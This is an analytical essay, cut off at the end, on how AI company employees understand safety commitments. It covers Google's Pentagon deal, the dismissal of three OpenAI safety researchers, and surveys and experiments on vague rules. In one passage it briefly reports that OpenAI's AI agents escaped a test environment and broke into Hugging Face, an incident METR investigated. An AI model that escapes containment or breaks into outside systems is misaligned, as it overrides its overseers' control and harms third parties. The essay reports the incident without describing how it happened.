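By the end of February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reported that nearly 50 OpenAI employees and 175 Google employees had published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". The signers hoped their leaders would stand together and "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight.

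The word "continue" is puzzling because OpenAI had already accepted "all lawful uses" for unclassified work that month and, according to press reports, so had Google. Perhaps some signers hadn't heard. Others may have thought that unclassified work didn't matter much, or may have written as if their leaders had already refused because it was a tactful way to ask them to.

Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind researcher whose resignation essay came up earlier, organised a separate letter to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The New York Times counted more than 100 signers, and Turner says about 250 had signed within a day or two. The signers asked Dean to stop any deal that allowed surveillance of American citizens or autonomous weapons without human oversight.

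In a footnote, the signers told Dean that many of them also opposed warrantless surveillance of people in other countries. They had left this out of their request because they thought that would improve its chances, a decision Turner now regrets. Without the footnote, a reader would have concluded that the signers cared only about Americans, so a letter's demands can be a poor guide to what its signers believe.

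Neither letter is good evidence that staff were confused about a rule. Google had already removed its old list, and the signers were asking for new red lines. People can also oppose autonomous weapons without knowing anything about a contract's terms.

### The classified deal

In late April, news leaked that Google was close to an agreement to put its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse classified work, but Google still signed the agreement.

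According to press reports, Google's agreement lets the Pentagon use the company's models for any lawful government purpose. It also says that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, and that Google does not intend it for either. Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

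Lawyers and other experts told Nolan that the sentence about surveillance in Google's contract places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon, though an engineer who read only that sentence might think the contract prohibited surveillance. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI read the terms as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. He had also studied OpenAI's contract and thought its published wording at least seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the company's models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, though unpublished parts of the contract might undermine this.

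Google's terms are clearer than OpenAI's about who would prevail if a model refused a lawful request from the military. OpenAI's staff could not tell, but on Bullock's reading, the Pentagon prevails at Google. If a manager asked a Google engineer to loosen a filter because it stopped analysts from searching purchased location records, the engineer might think the request was wrong but would have little reason to think it broke the contract.

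She would first need to know about the contract, however. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan anonymously that many staff were still unaware of the deal a week after the press reported it, because Google had never clearly told them that it was negotiating or had signed. Leaders had sent a memo saying that Google "proudly" works with the US military, but the researcher said it did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement. Some colleagues hadn't even heard about the protest letter. Turner gives a similar account under his own name. He learned of the deal from a group chat shortly before midnight and says Google never announced it internally.

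There was little overlap between the people who signed the April letter and the people who didn't know about the deal. The signers knew that a classified deal was likely and opposed it. They signed before anyone had reported the final terms, but they didn't need the terms to object to classified work of any kind. Colleagues who had never heard of the deal couldn't have formed a view on it, so the absence of their signatures isn't evidence of whether they approved.

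Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Project Maven (not the author of the Fortune article), says Google shut down many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which may explain why news spreads less easily inside the company now. She left years ago and was a critic of the company, but the two current accounts are consistent with her description.

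### Google's position

Google did not answer Fortune's questions about the deal. Its managers have argued that giving the military access to its commercial models, on standard industry terms, is a responsible way to support national security. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar language. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. The risk of similar treatment gave Google a serious business reason to sign.

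Bloomberg reported that on 11 February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. This is some evidence that Google still turns down military work on ethical grounds, and that it kept some limits after removing the 2018 list.

But Google's official reason for withdrawing was a lack of resources. If staff heard only that, they could not have learned that an ethics review had taken place or what had led to the decision. Declining a project on principle gives a company a good opportunity to show its engineers where its limits are, and Google seems not to have used it. It may have wanted to avoid annoying a large customer.

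### Turner's attempt to hold Google to its promises

Turner's essay mainly describes what happened when he tried to get Google to commit itself before it signed. In February he emailed Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud about separate contracts with the Department of Homeland Security and got no reply. In March, senior managers told him not to worry about the Pentagon because Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. Turner didn't believe this and wrote a memo explaining why he expected Google to give in. One of his reasons was how vague its principles had become.

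The managers may have been sincere. They were predicting other people's decisions, and they turned out to be wrong. An employee who heard the prediction as a commitment would have had no reason to object until the contract was signed, when it was too late.

Turner also drafted a 25-page proposal with two rules for military customers. One required appropriate human control each time a weapon engaged a target. The other prohibited using AI to turn bulk data into intelligence on people not already under investigation. He listed permitted uses as well, such as logistics and defence against incoming munitions.

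Most of the proposal was about who would apply the rules. A seven-person body of senior staff, chosen by the chief scientist, would advise on contracts, with two seats held by Google Cloud. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days. Google's leaders could override its advice, but a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose any override. If a government insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal memos explaining why the intended uses were lawful.

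Under this procedure, employees would have known who decides hard cases and when leaders had made an exception, whatever the merits of Turner's two rules. But it might have been unworkable, because the Pentagon was insisting on models without such restrictions. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would probably have refused, and he thinks Google should then have walked away.

On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they passed him to more junior colleagues, who liked it but said an answer would take months. Google's deal with the Pentagon became public later that month, and Turner resigned.

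Turner also accuses some of Google's leaders of breaking a promise they had made as individuals. In 2018 Hassabis, Dean and Google DeepMind itself signed a Future of Life Institute pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google revised its own principles in 2025, but that did not withdraw anyone's signature. Turner thinks signers who stayed at the company after the deal should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say openly that they no longer hold to it, or leave.

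The disagreement is partly about what "support" means. Turner thinks it covers building an AI model and selling it, without enforceable limits, to a military that wants autonomous weapons. Someone who stayed could answer that a contract does not support a use merely by failing to prohibit it. The pledge does not define the word or name anyone to decide what it covers. Turner and Google's leaders also disagree about military work itself, but a clearer pledge would at least have made it possible to tell whether its signers had broken it.

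Turner acknowledges some of his account's limits. He does not quote private conversations without permission, and he tells readers to give his descriptions less weight because they can't check them. He also infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks such a threat would have won at least one binding clause. That inference is weak, since Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon and may have argued hard in private and lost. The policy staff might also explain the delay differently. The account is much stronger on what Turner did and wrote, partly because he has published a version of the proposal.

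### OpenAI dismisses three safety employees

The Google letters were about which customers the company should serve, whereas a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 was about how safety staff may do their own jobs. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Wang had asked in March for independent lawyers to examine the Pentagon contract. Nobody has produced evidence linking that request to her dismissal.

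Two of them had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. METR published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI did not say what the violations were or link them to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

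The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the working norms of the time. They describe the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and write that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They say Korbak made every effort to follow those policies as they then stood.

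OpenAI responded in a post on X the next day, saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

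The letter gives a different explanation for each of the three. The table lists what each person says they relied on and what a written rule would have had to cover to settle the matter.

| Employee | What the employee relied on, by their own account | What a written rule would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI's long-standing norms for working with outside groups, and the investigation's policies as they stood | What METR may see, and who approves anything beyond that |
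| Balesni | Support from senior people, regular checks with his managers, and removing sensitive details before sharing documents | Whose approval counts, and how to record it |
| Wang | Permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, which she later asked the IT department to remove | When such permission ends, and what to do after opening a message by accident |

Korbak says that OpenAI told him verbally, but never in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that humans can monitor what the models are planning. He says he was discussing this work with board members and senior executives. Wang says she reported opening the sensitive email to the executive within minutes.

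All three also deny being the source of an article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model. They write that colleagues were repeating a rumour about a leaked memo to the board, and that nobody at OpenAI had ever raised this allegation with them.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The letter comes from people defending their reputations, and OpenAI may hold messages that would make the letter look very different. The company has legitimate reasons to say little, since the details could be confidential and it could face a lawsuit. But OpenAI could support its claim of "clear policies" by publishing the relevant passages with their dates, without disclosing anything about the three employees.

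### Rules that staff learn from practice

OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear and the employees' claim that they followed the norms of the time could both be true. Suppose a company has a written rule that staff must get approval before sending internal documents to outsiders. During an urgent investigation, people send dozens of documents without approval because the evaluators are waiting, and managers who see this don't object. After a month, a new team member would reasonably conclude that the rule doesn't apply to the investigation. Snook called this practical drift. The written rule is still clear, and someone who enforces it later can truthfully say that the employee broke it.

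A rule learned from practice can develop faster than a policy department can write one, and an experienced colleague can explain it with examples. Employees who relied on it, though, have no written rule to show when managers change or a leak makes everyone nervous. If Balesni believed that senior people supported his work, he may have been right, but a director who encourages a project hasn't necessarily authorised its participants to share particular documents.

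The timing of the published guidance partly fits the employees' account. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, GovAI's paper on outside assessors who work inside AI companies, came out on 21 September. It treats how evaluators gather information, what they may disclose and how they escalate disputes as questions that companies still have to settle. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors a day later, including time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. METR had published its report on Hugging Face several weeks earlier. OpenAI's public principles came too late to guide Korbak, though the company may have had earlier internal rules that covered his messages in detail.

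Korbak and his co-authors write that when last month's normal conduct becomes grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." This uncertainty is worst for the employees who talk to evaluators most often. Suppose an engineer answers 20 borderline questions from an outside evaluator during an investigation, and each answer has an independent 1% chance of later counting as a violation. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, compared with 1% for a colleague who answers only one such question.

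The engineer can avoid the risk by declining all 20 questions. On these invented figures, 99% of her answers would have caused no trouble, so the evaluator would lose a lot of useful information for very little gain in confidentiality. She would tell the evaluator that she isn't sure she can discuss it, and might not think of this as deciding to stay silent about safety.

It is unknown whether this has happened at OpenAI. The dismissed employees say in their letter that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, and Wang wrote that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". They are probably in touch with some of those colleagues, but they also have an interest in describing the effects of their dismissal as serious. The law may offer such staff little reassurance. California protects whistleblowers who report to public authorities or to certain people inside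 the company, and answering METR's questions may not count as either.

A company in an emergency can't wait for a finished policy, but it could send the team a dated, one-page instruction that lists what the team may share and names someone to decide everything else. The company could also promise in it not to punish anyone who follows it in good faith. Some staff might dislike this, because a written rule could well be stricter than the practice it replaces. Requiring approval for every message to METR would have slowed the investigation. But Korbak would at least have known what he was allowed to share, and METR could have complained openly about the delay.

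### What OpenAI has since put in writing

The dismissed employees asked OpenAI to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". They also asked it to keep Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a section on discussions with employees, and the assessors may talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work they are examining. The three had feared that the company might use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but its agreement with METR shows that it did not.

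Apollo Research's published terms say that it cannot publish information based on its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells one of Apollo's six evaluators that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If Apollo finds this in the system's logs, it can publish the finding, though OpenAI has the right to request redactions of confidential information. If there are no logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's statement. This protects OpenAI from having a mistaken remark published as fact, and the engineer need not worry about seeing her words in a report. But OpenAI then learns that somebody told Apollo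 about the weekend, and in a small team it may easily guess who.

These terms specify what Apollo may do with the engineer's remark, but not whether she was allowed to make it. OpenAI may have told its staff in internal guidance whether they can make such remarks, but there seems to be no public version, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has granted the letter's request.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce can take disagreements over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, including directly. Transluce will also give the committee its complete, unredacted findings. An employee who knew about this arrangement could therefore know that the board committee had received her information even if it was left out of the public report.

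The agreements give less access than Altman promised. Transluce says its six-week pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers were disappointed. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks OpenAI may be retreating from Altman's pledge, because the company presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and did not mention his. An OpenAI engineer who remembered Altman's words from September might wrongly assume that, under the November terms, she could speak to an assessor as freely as to a colleague.

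Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as essential to the arrangement. The three dismissed employees wanted something similar for staff, with OpenAI stating the conditions openly so that people could decide how to work within them.

### Counting signatures

Journalists often report how many people signed a letter, but the number can mislead because it depends on the day it was counted. The letter to Jeff Dean had more than 100 signers in one account and about 250 in another. The April letter grew from close to 600 signers to around 1,000, though the figure of 1,000 comes from one anonymous researcher.

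The signers' share also depends on which staff they are compared with. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had roughly 190,000 employees at the end of 2025, so 1,000 signers would be about 0.5% of them, but most of those employees don't build AI models. The 200 people who signed in 2024 were about 5% of Google DeepMind, which implies a staff of around 4,000. If everyone who signed the letter to Dean had worked there and the lab had not grown, they would have been about 6% of its staff. Some of them worked in Google's separate research division, and the lab may well have grown, so the share was probably lower.

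A letter's signatures are an imperfect record of who agrees with it. Turner thought refusing all classified contracts was the wrong limit, but he signed the April letter because he preferred that limit to none. Other supporters will have left it unsigned because they feared for their jobs, disliked one sentence or never received the link.

A letter signed by a small share of a lab's employees could have the support of few of them or of most. Suppose 250 people sign a letter at a lab of 4,000, and everyone who signs agrees with it. If 90% of the staff have heard of the letter and 80% of those who agree with it are willing to sign, then about 350 people agree (250 ÷ (0.9 × 0.8)), or about 9% of the staff. If only half have heard of it and only 20% of those who agree are willing to sign, then 2,500 people agree (250 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2)), or about 63%.

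Turner knows of only one other person who left Google over the Pentagon deal, a director who worked on Android security. That also doesn't necessarily mean nearly everyone else accepted the deal. Leaving a job is hard, and the anonymous researcher who told Nolan that the deal clashed with the lab's values was still working there. Departure essays also leave out employees who thought the contract was reasonable, since they had no reason to write one.

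Letters also record opposition better than confusion, because it is easier to gather signatures for a demand than for a question. Someone who doesn't understand a policy is more likely to ask a colleague, or do nothing, than to start a petition. The dismissed OpenAI employees are an exception, since unclear rules were one of their main complaints, but they raised it publicly only after losing their jobs. They mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed another petition, called Pacing the Frontier. If a similar petition now attracted far fewer names, that would be some evidence that staff had become more afraid, but it would not show how many knew what they were allowed to tell METR.

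## What staff say in surveys and interviews

There seems to be no published survey of whether staff at the leading AI companies understand their employers' safety commitments. A survey could show how many employees are confused about a commitment, which a list of signatures can't. Selling and Strimling (2026) write in *Shaping AI from within* that the role of AI developers as agents of self-regulation "remains underexplored".

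Existing studies cover related matters, such as whether staff know how to report a concern, whether they have kept quiet about one, and how much authority companies give their ethics specialists. The Future of Life Institute surveys companies for its safety index, but not their staff. Five of the nine companies in the summer 2026 index completed the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

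### What insiders told the AI Whistleblower Initiative

In its campaign for published whistleblowing policies, AIWI reported that many of the current and former AI company employees it interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One said they were not well informed about the procedures and added, "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected subtle, indirect consequences for using the official channels, rather than dismissal.

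The first remark applies to safety commitments as well as to reporting. If asking how to report feels like announcing a complaint, some people will choose not to find out. An engineer who asks whether her model needs another test probably attracts less suspicion, but the same discomfort could discourage her from asking about a military customer.

When AIWI announced the campaign, it did not disclose how many people it had interviewed, how it had found them or which companies they came from. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are also likely to be more worried about reporting than their colleagues are. AIWI said that every insider it had spoken to wanted companies to publish their policies, which would be surprising in a random sample of staff. It did say that it had a fairly good impression of at least one company's system. The interviews took place before Anthropic published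 its reporting policy and OpenAI revised its own, so awareness may have improved since.

### The 2026 survey

AIWI has since developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. AIWI invites employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take part. The core survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. The questions cover which concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist.

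An anonymous survey needs a way to exclude people who don't work at these companies. AIWI recruits through channels that give some indication of who is responding, and it includes trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer. It also looks for odd patterns in how people move through the form and removes contradictory responses. These checks should catch most pranksters, but a former employee with a grudge might pass them all.

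Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer. That protects them, but if many skip that one, AIWI won't be able to tell whether a problem is common across the industry or concentrated at one company. AIWI says it will not rank the companies, which gives loyal staff less reason to flatter their employer.

Both partners favour whistleblowing. AIWI lists a Coventry scholar, Dimitrios Kafteranis, among the supporters of its publication campaign, and Coventry University's *AI whistleblowers* argues that only whistleblowers can provide governance fast enough to keep up with AI. This is a reason to read the exact wording of the questions when the results come out, though it doesn't make the survey unreliable.

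AIWI has promised a report but seems to have published no results as of early December 2026. Even a well-run survey on these topics would reveal more about reporting channels than about commitments.

AIWI has also collected 22 cases of insiders who spoke up, chosen from more than 70 it reviewed. One of them, Jack Poulson, spent about a month seeking clarification inside Google about Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and then resigned. In all six cases where the insider's name is public, the person tried internal channels first. But a question that a manager answers properly never becomes a whistleblowing case, so the collection can't show how often internal questions work.

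### Surveys about keeping quiet

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a much-quoted survey by the firm Movchan Agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

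The 82% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The question covered worries about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so someone who doubted a sales claim counted the same as someone who thought a model was dangerous. The "AI workers" surveyed may not have been researchers at the leading companies. The question was also about staying silent out of fear, so it would have missed an engineer who said nothing because she couldn't tell whether a rule applied.

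Executives may not notice when staff keep quiet. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees, in which 90% of the executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI. The respondents worked at businesses in general, not AI developers, but the result gives boards a reason to ask staff directly instead of relying on what managers think.

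*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) describes its survey sample better. In mid-2024, 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley completed the survey, about 60% of whom worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees. When asked how much the personal beliefs of their chief executive or founder influenced their products, 81% answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". Miklian and Hoelscher treat the results as exploratory.

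If engineers see their products as reflecting the chief executive's values, they may interpret a vague commitment by guessing what the chief executive would want. Markham's employees did something similar with their managers. But the survey didn't ask about rules, so this is only a plausible extension of its findings.

More than half of the same developers said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74% said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Some of the 74% may have had ordinary security features in mind. Still, many developers may recognise an ethical problem and go ahead anyway, which clearer rules would do little to change.

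### Interviews with responsible AI staff, 2019 to 2022

Three older studies describe in more detail what it is like to apply a company's principles: *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) and *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gathered their evidence before any AI company had published a safety framework. Most of the people in the first two studies worked on fairness and similar issues, often called responsible AI, while the third covered software engineers in general.

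| Study | Who took part | When | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people at 19 organisations, 21 of them in the US | Late 2019 | Convenience sampling and referrals |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly ethics staff at technology companies | About 2022 | Direct messages to more than 150 people, and referrals |
| Widder and colleagues | 115 survey respondents, 21 of whom also gave interviews | Survey from May to August 2022 | Online posts and a developer meetup |

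People in the earliest study often didn't know who was responsible for what. One recalled that when someone raised a new problem, people asked, "Whose job is this?" Eleven of the 26 participants volunteered for responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and some struggled to fit it into their performance reviews. A data scientist among them had seen ethical problems, but said that more senior people made the decisions and weren't open to scrutiny.

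Ali and colleagues found that product teams were mostly friendly to ethics specialists but did not have to follow their advice. The specialists wanted the authority to require changes before a launch, and without it they relied on persuasion and personal contacts. A director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because each team had its own standards. He also said he had never noticed an ethical problem close to a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

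One participant described recommending software that measures how fairly a model treats different groups. Engineers replied, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no clear answer. These engineers seem to have been willing to comply, but they couldn't tell from the principle of fairness when they had done enough. They would have the same problem with the words "sufficiently" and "acceptable" in today's safety frameworks.

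Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones. An engineer who reaches 85% on a poor measure may stop looking for harm, when without a target they might have kept looking.

Frequent reorganisations made the problem worse. An intern in Ali and colleagues' study had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried. If only a manager remembers an exception or an agreed interpretation, staff can lose access to it in a reorganisation even if the policy stays the same.

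### Does clarity help people who lack power?

Several participants thought speaking up was dangerous. One ethics specialist left a company because he expected to become the whistleblower if a problem surfaced near a launch, and saw no protections for himself. Widder and colleagues heard from engineers who depended on their salaries to support a family, or whose work visas gave them little time to find another job.

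One interviewee, who worked in the aid sector, quoted the organisation's code of ethics to senior managers when arguing for more checks on a job-matching app. The same person also said that, after an ethics concern, a director had warned them that their career in the sector was more or less over.

Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need power to fix ethical problems more than they need help spotting them. If that is also true at AI companies, clarifying commitments would achieve less than protecting staff or giving them a veto.

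Their evidence that power matters is good, but their method could not show that ethical problems are easy to recognize. They asked whether people had ever had an ethical concern about software they were asked to work on. Engineers who had built something harmful without noticing would have had nothing to report and probably wouldn't have answered. Only one of the 21 interviewees worked at a large technology company at the time.

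A clear rule can also give staff the power to refuse work. One survey respondent's company had a policy that nobody had to take part in software projects for military use, so an engineer there could refuse without proving that the work was harmful or persuading her manager.

Vague rules sometimes give power to specialists too. Rakova and colleagues cite research by Bamberger and Mulligan, which found that broadly worded privacy requirements made companies rely on their own privacy professionals, who gained autonomy and influence. The ethics staff in the other interviews also faced plenty of ambiguity but gained little influence from it. This may be because companies treated privacy officers' interpretations as authoritative but ethics specialists' interpretations as advice. If so, loose wording in a safety framework could work well when the company names someone to interpret it and follows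 that person's rulings.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to the leading AI companies today. The smallest company in Ali and colleagues' study had about 6,000 employees, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic had then. At most a sixth of the people the researchers contacted took part, and many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Concern about safety at the leading companies predated their frameworks. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, described a government-commissioned report on workers' worries, but being worried about safety is different from being unsure of the rules.

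### Codes of conduct and misconduct

Researchers have used much larger surveys to study ordinary codes of conduct, which cover matters such as bribery and conflicts of interest. Muel Kaptein, a Dutch scholar of business ethics, developed a questionnaire that divides an organisation's ethical culture into eight dimensions. One is clarity, or how concrete and understandable the organisation's expectations are. Others include whether managers set a good example and whether staff have the means to behave well and can discuss dilemmas openly.

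In *Toward Effective Codes* (2011), Kaptein surveyed US employees about their company's code and the misconduct they had seen. He asked about the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers supported it. Together, these factors explained much more of the variation in observed misconduct than simply having a code did.

Another of his studies from that year, *Understanding Unethical Behavior by Unraveling Ethical Culture*, compared work groups within one organisation. Six of the eight dimensions were associated with less observed misconduct, but clarity was not among them. This is some evidence against the idea that clearer rules lead to better conduct. However, most employees already know that they shouldn't take bribes, so extra clarity may add little to rules like that. It may matter more for AI safety commitments, because few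 engineers can work out by common sense whether a fine-tuned model needs a new biology test.

These correlations don't show that a better code reduces misconduct. A company that hires and manages people carefully may have both a clear code and honest staff. A company may also write a detailed code in response to a recent scandal. When the same person rates both the code and their colleagues' behaviour, a bad mood or a bad manager can lower both ratings.

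Surveys of observed misconduct can also make a clear rule look less effective than a vague one, because staff recognise a larger share of breaches when the rule is clear. Suppose one company has a vague rule and 100 breaches a year, of which staff recognise 20%, while another has a clear rule and 50 breaches, of which staff recognise 60%. Staff would report seeing 20 breaches at the first company and 30 at the second, even though the second had half as many breaches in total.

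### A test of understanding

Instead of only asking staff whether they understand the safety framework, as the EU's code of practice suggests, a company could test them with short scenarios, along these lines:

1. An outside evaluator writes 20 scenarios based on real work. Some are breaches, and others are permitted but look like breaches.
2. The officials responsible for the commitments each answer in writing, without consulting one another, before any staff take the test. The choices are "allowed", "not allowed" and "ask first".
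3. Staff say whether they understand the commitments, then answer the scenarios anonymously. They can consult any document they could use at work, because the aim is to test whether they can apply the rules and not whether they have memorised them.
4. The company compares the two sets of answers for each scenario and looks at the most common mistakes.

Suppose 200 engineers at a company take the test, and 180 of them (90%) say they understand its commitments. On average, those 180 give the officials' answer 56% of the time, and the other 20 give it 46% of the time. The overall score is 0.9 × 56% + 0.1 × 46% = 55%. If the company had asked engineers only whether they understood the commitments, it could have told its board that 90% did.

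Both figures can be true because people who are asked whether they understand a rule tend to think of obvious cases. The table shows invented results for five officials and the 200 engineers on five of the 20 scenarios.

| Scenario | Officials' answers | Engineers who agreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| A customer with no exception wants the model to aim a missile | Not allowed (5) | 95% |
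| A team wants to release a new model before its required tests | Not allowed (5) | 90% |
| An outside evaluator asks for a log that its agreement with the company covers | Allowed (5) | 45% |
| A government customer asks to remove a filter, as its written exception permits | Allowed (5) | 15% |
| A team wants to release a fine-tuned model that scores slightly higher in biology | Ask first (3), allowed (2) | 30% |

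An engineer who guessed at random would be right a third of the time, so a score of 15% on the government customer question suggests a shared mistake. Most engineers probably know the general rule but have never heard of the exception. The company could correct that with a short notice. The result for the evaluator's log is also worrying, because engineers who wrongly think they can't share the log will withhold information from the people checking the company's safety.

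The officials' disagreements with each other may be the most useful result. Suppose all five agree on 12 of the 20 scenarios and split on the other eight. If the engineers average 75% on the 12 and match the majority 25% of the time on the eight, they again score 55% overall (12 × 75% + 8 × 25%, divided by 20). In that case, they understand the settled rules fairly well, but the company has no agreed answer to teach them on the other eight. Marking them wrong on those would be unfair, and more training would not help.

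The pattern of disagreement would suggest what to fix. If the general counsel answers "allowed" and the head of safety "not allowed", they may be relying on different documents, such as a contract and the safety framework. If all the officials answer "ask first" but each names a different person, the company needs to decide who has authority.

If 200 engineers, randomly sampled from a much larger staff, took the test, a result near 50% on one scenario would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. For a team of 20 it would be about 22 points, too wide for useful comparisons between small teams. People taking the test would also know that there is a question to consider, and nobody points that out during an ordinary working day, so staff would probably recognise fewer breaches at work than on the test. A company might also fear that a written record of its officials disagreeing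 could be used against it in court.

Even if all five officials agree, they could be applying an exception the public doesn't know about. To check, the evaluator could give the same scenarios to a few careful outsiders who have only the public documents. If the outsiders answer "not allowed" where all five officials answer "allowed", the company's public promise is misleading, even if its staff score well.

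## Experiments on clear and vague rules

Experiments can test whether vague wording itself changes what people do, which surveys and case histories can't show. Experimenters randomly give some people a clear situation and others an unclear one, then compare their behaviour. Many participants in such experiments were students or paid online workers, and none of the experiments described here appears to have included AI company staff.

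### Bending a rule for 15 pence

*Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,620 people in the United States played a traffic-light game online. Each player moved a circle across a screen to a red light and then on to a finish line. Players started with 20 points, worth £1, and lost a point every second. They knew that the rule was to wait until the light turned green and that nobody would punish them for breaking it. In some versions the light went straight from red to green after 12 seconds. In others it turned yellow after nine seconds and green after 12.

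The share of players who waited for green was 58% without the yellow light and 39% with it. The whole difference came from people who left while the light was yellow. Leaving at 9 seconds instead of 12 saved them three points, or 15 pence. Hardly anyone left early to save the same 15 pence when there was no yellow light, so players seem to have used the yellow light as an excuse. The 58% is probably a reliable baseline, since Molleman and colleagues note that an early version of *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reported the same figure for the same task.

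Some players also watched a recording of an earlier player. When that person left at nine seconds, only 39% of players waited for green, even with no yellow light. The yellow light and the bad example together lowered compliance hardly more than either did alone. Watching someone obey the rule raised compliance only slightly, to 64%. A clear rule that colleagues openly bend may therefore work no better than an unclear one, which fits what happened at NASA. But at least 31% of players waited for green in every version, so some people follow a costly rule even when they have an excuse not to.

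The experiment is weaker evidence about wording than it first appears, because it made the situation less clear without changing the text of the rule. The rule still plainly prohibited leaving on yellow, since yellow isn't green. Molleman and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguously worded rule might have a different effect. The effect could be larger, since a phrase such as "sufficiently reduce risk" seems to offer a better excuse than a yellow light, but vague wording might also make some people more careful.

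### Choosing not to find out

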